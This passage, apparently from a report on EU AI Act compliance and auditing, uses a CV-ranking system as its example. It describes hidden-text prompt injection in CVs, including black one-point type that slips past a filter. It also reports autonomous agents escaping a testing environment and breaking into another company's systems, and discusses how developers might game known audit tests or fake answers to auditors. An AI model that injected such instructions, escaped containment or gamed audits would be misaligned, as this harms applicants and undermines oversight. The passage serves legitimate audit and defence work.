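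That standard, EN 18286:2026, is about quality management, the subject of Article 17. It covers how a provider organises responsibilities, controls changes and keeps documents over a system's life. It changes little for Articles 10 and 15, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that it "changes everything". The standard can help the ranking firm show that it has a procedure for testing unfamiliar certificates, but not that the software passed those tests.

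No harmonised standard yet gives a presumption of conformity for Article 10 or Article 15:

| Subject | Standard or draft | Article | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | 17 | Referenced in the Official Journal |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |

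EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt them by the end of August 2027 for a presumption of conformity to exist when the recruitment rules begin in December. Even then, firms would have little time to apply them.

Before accepting a delivered standard, the European Commission will check whether it is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. A standard that told providers only to "test relevant changes to inputs" should fail, because the ranking firm could test typos and ignore foreign certificates. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

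If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which create the same presumption. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the standards failed its assessment. It was also considering filling the gaps with guidance, which would help firms but create no presumption.

Firms should also check whether following a "European" document creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Tamponi and colleagues note that the EU has adopted ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international report on testing the robustness of neural networks. The report gives an overview of methods, and following it creates no such presumption.

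### What the shortcuts in Article 42 leave unproved

Article 42 offers three other ways to gain a presumption. Under the first, a system is presumed to meet Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the specific setting in which people will use it. The ranking firm's records from German employers could help it gain this presumption. But the presumption covers only paragraph 4 of Article 10, so the firm would still have to deal with its wrong labels and its shortage of applicants from outside the EU.

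The other two routes cover cybersecurity, one through a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act and the other through the Cyber Resilience Act. The 2026 amendments wrote the second route into the AI Act to make it more visible. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

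The ranking firm may not be able to use this last route. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software products and the remote services that support them, so a program installed on an employer's computers would normally qualify, but a service that recruiters use only in a browser may not.

Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't show that a firm's system is accurate or robust, since the European Commission's *Recital 77* expressly keeps those requirements separate. If the PDF reader accidentally drops the second column of a CV, the firm can't cite that compliance as a defence. The recital also calls for the security risk assessment to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but it isn't binding, and a hurried assessment might cover passwords and updates while missing hidden text.

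Standards offer limited help so far. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard, published on 18 November 2026, sets out generic principles. More than 30 are being developed. The firm should therefore test for prompt injection whichever route it uses.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After the sale, the firm has to keep collecting evidence of how its software performs, following a plan in its technical documentation. The plan might commit it to checking the mix of applicants monthly and comparing interview results between groups quarterly. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a standard template for such plans. The 2026 amendments instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment rules begin.

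Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination at work. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link to its system, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has drafted guidance and a reporting form and took comments on them until 7 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

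The value of incident reporting depends heavily on the monitoring plan, because a firm can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Suppose an update makes the PDF reader lose the employment dates in a CV layout that mainly older applicants use, and employers reject 300 of them. This could be unlawful age discrimination, and so a serious incident. A firm that compares results by age every week would soon notice and have to report it, but without any such check it might never learn of the problem.

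### Market surveillance and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems. They can demand documents and data sets, and source code if other checks aren't enough. They can also order the firm to fix the software or withdraw it from the market. Applicants can complain to them directly. Under the 2026 amendments, a public body that enforces equality law can obtain the firm's documentation through the market surveillance authority. This may be the most practical way to investigate suspected bias.

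The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a large model developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The ranking firm builds on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it instead. The AI Office can inspect premises, seal records and accept binding commitments from a company. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply, or up to €50,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €365 million.

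A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, including those under Articles 10 and 15, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the ranking firm has a turnover of €10 million, it can be fined at most €300,000. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

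The amendments also added fines for breaching the rule on written agreements with model suppliers. That gives the ranking firm some leverage if the supplier refuses to provide information the firm needs. Data protection authorities can impose separate fines under the GDPR.

### Can one robustness standard fit every system?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi and colleagues argue that a standard for all AI systems can't specify adequate robustness tests. They compare two medical image classifiers that use the same broad type of neural network. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. The developers of the other, which detects signs of tuberculosis, trained it on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured the change in AUC, but neither test could replace the other.

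In its request, the Commission allows standards to include specifications for particular uses and expects them to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing between them. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that current plans will achieve this. The existing international series on robustness covers only neural networks and treats them as one group. Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system, in which general standards define terms and principles and more specific ones list the changes that matter in each field. A regularly updated repository would collect tests, benchmarks and providers' experience.

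Such a recruitment standard could list scanned pages, two-column layouts and unfamiliar certificates, and set a minimum number of test CVs for each group. This would make it much harder for a firm to choose only the tests it expects to pass.

The drawback is that writing a separate standard for each field could take much longer than the three-plus years CEN and CENELEC needed to produce one general standard. The repository would be quicker to update, but its contents would not create a presumption of conformity, and providers might mostly contribute tests that suit their own products. A reasonable compromise would be a general standard that makes providers justify which changes they test, with annexes for the most common high-risk uses. Tamponi and colleagues' layered design would allow this, since their specific standards would build on the general ones.

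### Who writes the standards?

Standards used to deal mainly with product safety. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights might appear to be a new challenge, and said it had asked for expertise in those rights. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the standards committee to publish its minutes, working documents and members' affiliations, and wanted consultants to name their clients.

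The group relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The 2016 ruling treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the 2024 ruling found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the rulings don't apply to drafts. Releasing working documents could also harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, and the Commission reviews the result.

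The two sides also disagree about industry's influence. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It adds that drafting technical standards requires industry's knowledge. But an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complainant wants consultants to disclose those clients. The Commission has no list of the experts' affiliations.

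Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced these suggestions two days later. They don't oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. The Commission's legal distinction is sound, but openness is most useful during drafting, when outsiders can still question why a robustness test leaves out a particular group.

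### Did the postponement help?

The EU's legislators justified postponing the high-risk rules by arguing that without standards and national authorities, compliance would cost far more than necessary. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline doesn't change those requirements.

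The delay has a different drawback for job applicants, who must wait 16 more months for the protection of Articles 10 and 15, and perhaps longer where employers use software that was already on sale by then. Waiting for usable standards was a reasonable aim, but the new dates will apply even if the standards are late again. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends largely on what CEN and CENELEC deliver in 2027.

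### Certificates and enforcement outside the AI Act

Many companies advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks the organisation's management system, so certification is more independent than internal control. However, the Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective are different. A certificate could help the ranking firm show that it has orderly procedures, but it creates no presumption of conformity and doesn't show how well the software ranks people.

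NIST's voluntary framework involves even less checking, since organisations can use it without a certificate or official assessment. It can help the ranking firm decide what to test, but an employer that wants proof has to ask the firm for the test results.

American companies still face enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it issued subpoenas to AI developers, which compel them to hand over information but aren't findings that they broke the law. Its general powers don't require a provider to prepare a technical file before selling recruitment software, as the AI Act will. But if the ranking firm told American employers that its software treated all applicants equally, while its own tests showed that it missed far more of those with foreign certificates, those results could become evidence of deception.

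## How is an audit carried out, and how much can it establish?

A test produces a result, such as the share of suitable applicants that the ranking software misses. Auditors judge whether such results, together with other evidence, support a claim made about the system. For example, if the firm measures how well its model handles typos and then advertises software that can handle any CV, the result doesn't support that claim, even if the test itself is good.

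The firm's own staff, a customer, an auditing company or a public authority can carry out an audit. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework specifies how to audit robustness, so the steps below mostly follow the requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues collected from earlier research. The same steps work equally well for claims about security, privacy and data governance.

1. The auditor fixes the scope by recording the product's version, its parts, its intended use and anything the audit leaves out.
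2. Before any testing, the firm and the auditor write down each claim, with the conditions it covers and the criterion a result has to meet.
3. They agree in writing what the auditor may query, open, copy and publish.
4. The auditor collects existing evidence, such as test reports, logs, contracts and interviews with staff.
5. The auditor repeats some of the firm's tests and adds new ones where the evidence is thin.
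6. The auditor judges whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
7. The auditor records the limits, such as components that nobody could examine or groups with too few test CVs.
8. They list the changes that would reopen the conclusion, such as a new model, a new country or a newly published attack.

### Deciding what to check

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published 43 requirements for a robustness audit. They searched for studies of AI robustness that mentioned practitioners and used interviews or surveys, found 2,890 records, and derived the requirements from the 74 they kept. They then invited 1,720 people they had found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. The 128 people who gave usable answers produced 5,504 ratings, 81.2% of which were a 4 or 5.

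Two respondents pointed out that the list omitted components from other companies, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. Under it, auditors must identify outside models, data and services, and explain how limited access to these components restricts their conclusions. The ranking firm depends on a downloaded language model and a third-party PDF library, but could easily overlook this requirement.

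The ratings show that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but not that audits which follow them catch more problems. Owotogbe and colleagues haven't yet tried the requirements in real audits, and a requirement such as having a clear scope is easy to agree with. Only 8.3% of the people invited replied, and those interested in auditing were probably more likely to reply.

An auditor also needs to know which checks fit which legal duty. In December 2025 Buscemi and colleagues published a mapping from the AI Act's duties to methods of checking compliance. The mapping has eleven headings: the seven from the 2019 Guidelines, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Buscemi and colleagues label each method as a control or a test, and state whether it examines the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

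The balance between controls and tests varies greatly between requirements. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness and safety are tests, including red teaming, where people attack the system to find its weaknesses. Privacy and data governance has nine methods, and the only test checks that data are encrypted. An auditor who used only the methods in the mapping could approve the firm's privacy measures without checking whether the model leaks CVs. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the mapping as exhaustive. They illustrate it with one system, which detects cyberattacks on vehicle networks at the Swedish manufacturer Scania.

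In September 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues examined which risks the Act is meant to address. They classified 27 of the 87 requirements they had extracted as addressing risks specific to AI, and derived a list of 40 sources of risk, including wrong labels, data poisoning and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily).

The list doesn't name distribution shift, but it includes "lack of robustness" and "insufficiently representative data", so a thoughtful auditor would still consider the unfamiliar certificates. Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to look for all foreseeable risks. Four AI specialists from one institution did the classification, using the Act's text from before the 2026 amendments. They agreed least about which requirements concern AI risks, and lawyers might well have classified them differently.

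Punzi and colleagues wrote more concrete questions for recruitment software. One is whether the provider has identified events in other companies' systems, such as an update to a language model, that could cause errors. Good evidence would include version records, a fallback and alerts for unusual patterns in the scores.

### What different kinds of access reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor, like an attacker, can have black-box access, which allows only queries, or white-box access to the whole model, which the auditor may also fine-tune. Grey-box access lies in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documents and internal test results.

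| Access | What an auditor of the ranking software could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Different miss rates for different groups; scores that change with typos or hidden text | A backdoor with an unknown trigger; whether the filter or the model stopped an attack |
| Some internal information | The model's exact probability of producing a given sentence | Most of the model's inner workings |
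| The whole model | Stronger attacks; more of the CVs it has memorised; abilities that training has suppressed | Where the data came from; who can change the model |
| Code, data and documents | Wrong formulas, bad labels, missing contracts, weak tests | How the live product behaves |

Querying a system gives auditors evidence about the system itself, whereas a document may describe a version that the firm has since changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this reason that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit.

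Black-box access is often not enough. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, whereas someone with the weights can calculate which change to a CV would raise its score fastest. Even partial access helps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that auditors who can see a model's probabilities can estimate its behaviour more accurately than by sampling its answers. If the software invents a qualification in one summary out of 1,000, an auditor who relies on sampling might need thousands of queries to find it.

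Companies resist giving auditors access because they fear exposing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any calculation on a model without being able to copy its weights. The ranking firm could allow this on a computer in its own office. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get even that. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that insiders don't see everything either, since users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that never appears in a company's controlled tests.

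An auditor can gain more from extra queries than from more access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. In one task, the networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For larger networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

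The second task was to catch a company that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more.

The last task was to detect lies by four language models. Auditors with full access and the most data averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds, where extra access or data sometimes made the result worse. A detector with a high score may therefore have learned only the examples its makers collected.

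The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and better auditing methods might reveal more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who wants to compare the ranking software's miss rates should ask for more CVs before asking for the weights. An auditor who suspects the firm of faking its answers needs to see inside the model.

### A worked audit of the CV-ranking system

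Suppose a large employer hires an auditor to examine version B of the ranking software, which was trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8. The audit covers office and sales jobs at private employers in Germany. The auditor gets an ordinary customer licence, the source code, the training records and the use of a computer at the firm's office that holds the weights. All the results are invented.

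| Property | Claim and criterion | Test | Invented result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Scanning a CV changes the decision to invite or reject for at most 3% of applicants | Print and scan 2,000 CVs, then compare the decisions with those for the original files | 38 decisions changed (1.9%; 95% interval 1.3–2.6%) | Supported, with a warning |
| Security | A CV-writing agency with a licence and 200 attempts per CV can use hidden text to get at most 5% of rejected CVs invited | Attack 60 rejected CVs, adapting to the firm's filter | 9 attacks succeeded (15%; 95% interval 7–27%) | Contradicted |
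| Privacy | Someone with the weights can identify at most 5% of the people in the training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Membership inference on 2,000 people in the training data and 2,000 outside it | 46 members (2.3%) and 2 outsiders named | Undecided |
| Data governance | Every training record has a known employer, a date and a documented legal basis | Check 300 records picked at random | 291 complete, 9 without a legal basis | Contradicted |

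The robustness result meets its criterion, because even the upper end of the interval is below 3%. The auditor had also planned to check two-column CVs separately, because the PDF reader is known to handle them poorly. The decision changed for 24 of the 300 two-column CVs, or 8%, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The claim is true on average but misleading for these applicants. The auditor therefore asks the firm to state both figures and to send scanned two-column CVs to a recruiter.

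To test security, the firm had tried well-known tricks on 500 CVs. None had worked, which makes a success rate above 0.6% unlikely for those tricks. But the auditor read the filter's code and saw that it counts all black text as visible. Instructions in black one-point type got past it, although no recruiter would notice them. The firm's test still provides some evidence of security against applicants who copy tricks from the internet, but the firm should limit its claim to those attackers until it has fixed the filter and the auditor has attacked it again.

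The privacy result of 2.3% is well below 5%, but it is uncertain because the measured false-positive rate depends on just two people. The true rate at the attack's chosen threshold could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.4%. If it is near the lower end, the attacker could use a looser threshold, stay within the permitted 0.1% and identify more members, possibly over 5%. The firm held back only 2,000 CVs from training, so the auditor can't get a better estimate from the existing data. For its next training run, the firm could generate 21,000 invented CVs, add a random 1,000 of them to the training data and use the rest as outsiders. This would give a much more precise estimate, but for invented CVs rather than real ones.

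A single bad record contradicts a claim about every record. All nine came from a former customer whose contract the firm can't find, and the lineage records show another 531 from the same source. Unless the firm finds the contract or another legal basis, it should delete all 540 and retrain the model. The auditor would then have to repeat the robustness, security and privacy tests on the new model, including the test that version B passed.

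The auditor can report one supported claim with a warning, two contradicted claims and one open question. These findings don't justify certifying the software as trustworthy, but they are enough for the employer to make a decision. It could, for example, use the software for scanned single-column CVs and require a new filter and a cleaned data set before renewing the contract.

### What real audits have found

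Public auditors have mostly found ordinary neglect. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, checked nine government algorithms against a list of basic requirements. Only three met them all (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of the three matches traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police hadn't checked their crime-forecasting system for bias.

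The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs, and couldn't itself check that the judgements were correct. Many employers that buy CV-ranking software will be in the same position. The Court chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and their impact on the public, as its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains. Their failure rate therefore doesn't apply to government algorithms in general.

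The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) was a later survey, broader but less detailed. In it, 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these, they had not weighed the benefits against the risks, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The Court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

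The closest real counterpart to the worked audit is a set of audits by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited companies that make AI recruitment tools. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools* reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The ICO (2024) announced that the companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

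Many of the companies monitored accuracy and bias, but the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* also describes cases with too little accuracy testing. Some tools guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes just from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* mentions a company that may have trained and tested its tool on the same data.

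These audits were voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined. Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes that they also excluded generative AI. They therefore provide little evidence about products that rank CVs with a language model.

A Dutch investigation from February 2026 found a much more damaging error in OXREC, an algorithm the country's probation service uses to estimate whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend. Judges see the resulting advice. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the formulas for the two groups had been swapped since 2018. The algorithm also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and ignored serious psychological problems. The service used algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year.

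The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) calculated in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) that the swapped formulas led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl reports 20%. Most of the wrong assessments were too low. The probation service has stopped using the systems.

When researchers warned the justice ministry about OXREC in 2020, their concern was that its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. Swapped formulas still produce plausible scores, so someone who looks only at individual results could easily miss the error. Comparing the code with the original specification should reveal it quickly, which is a good reason to give auditors the code and documents even for a simple algorithm.

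### Independence, known tests and expiry dates

An auditor can have excellent access and still depend too much on the company being audited. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation into autonomous OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers may have answered those questions well, but readers can't know what they would have found by investigating others.

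Auditors inside a company tend to see more than outsiders but are less free to criticise. The ranking firm can give its auditor more freedom by paying a fixed fee in advance, letting the auditor choose the tests and agreeing that the auditor may publish unfavourable findings. It also helps if a customer hires the auditor, as in the worked example, although a customer that has already bought the software may want favourable findings too.

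Tests lose their value when the firm knows them in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can adjust a model's outputs on known test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. If the firm obtained the auditor's 2,000 scanned CVs, it could train on them and pass without improving on any others. The auditor should therefore keep some CVs secret and replace them for each audit. The firm could also submit a model prepared specially for the audit, so the auditor can record the hash of the model file and later check that customers receive the same file. If the product runs only on the firm's servers, the auditor can send test CVs through an ordinary customer account and compare the scores with those from the audit.

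Even sound conclusions go out of date, some faster than others. The result for scanned CVs should hold until the firm changes the model or the PDF reader, or the mix of layouts shifts. The security result could become outdated even if the product stays the same, because attackers improve, as successive models did on AISI's hardened network. The auditor should give each finding its own expiry date, perhaps six months for hidden text and a year for scanned CVs, in addition to the list of changes that would end it sooner.
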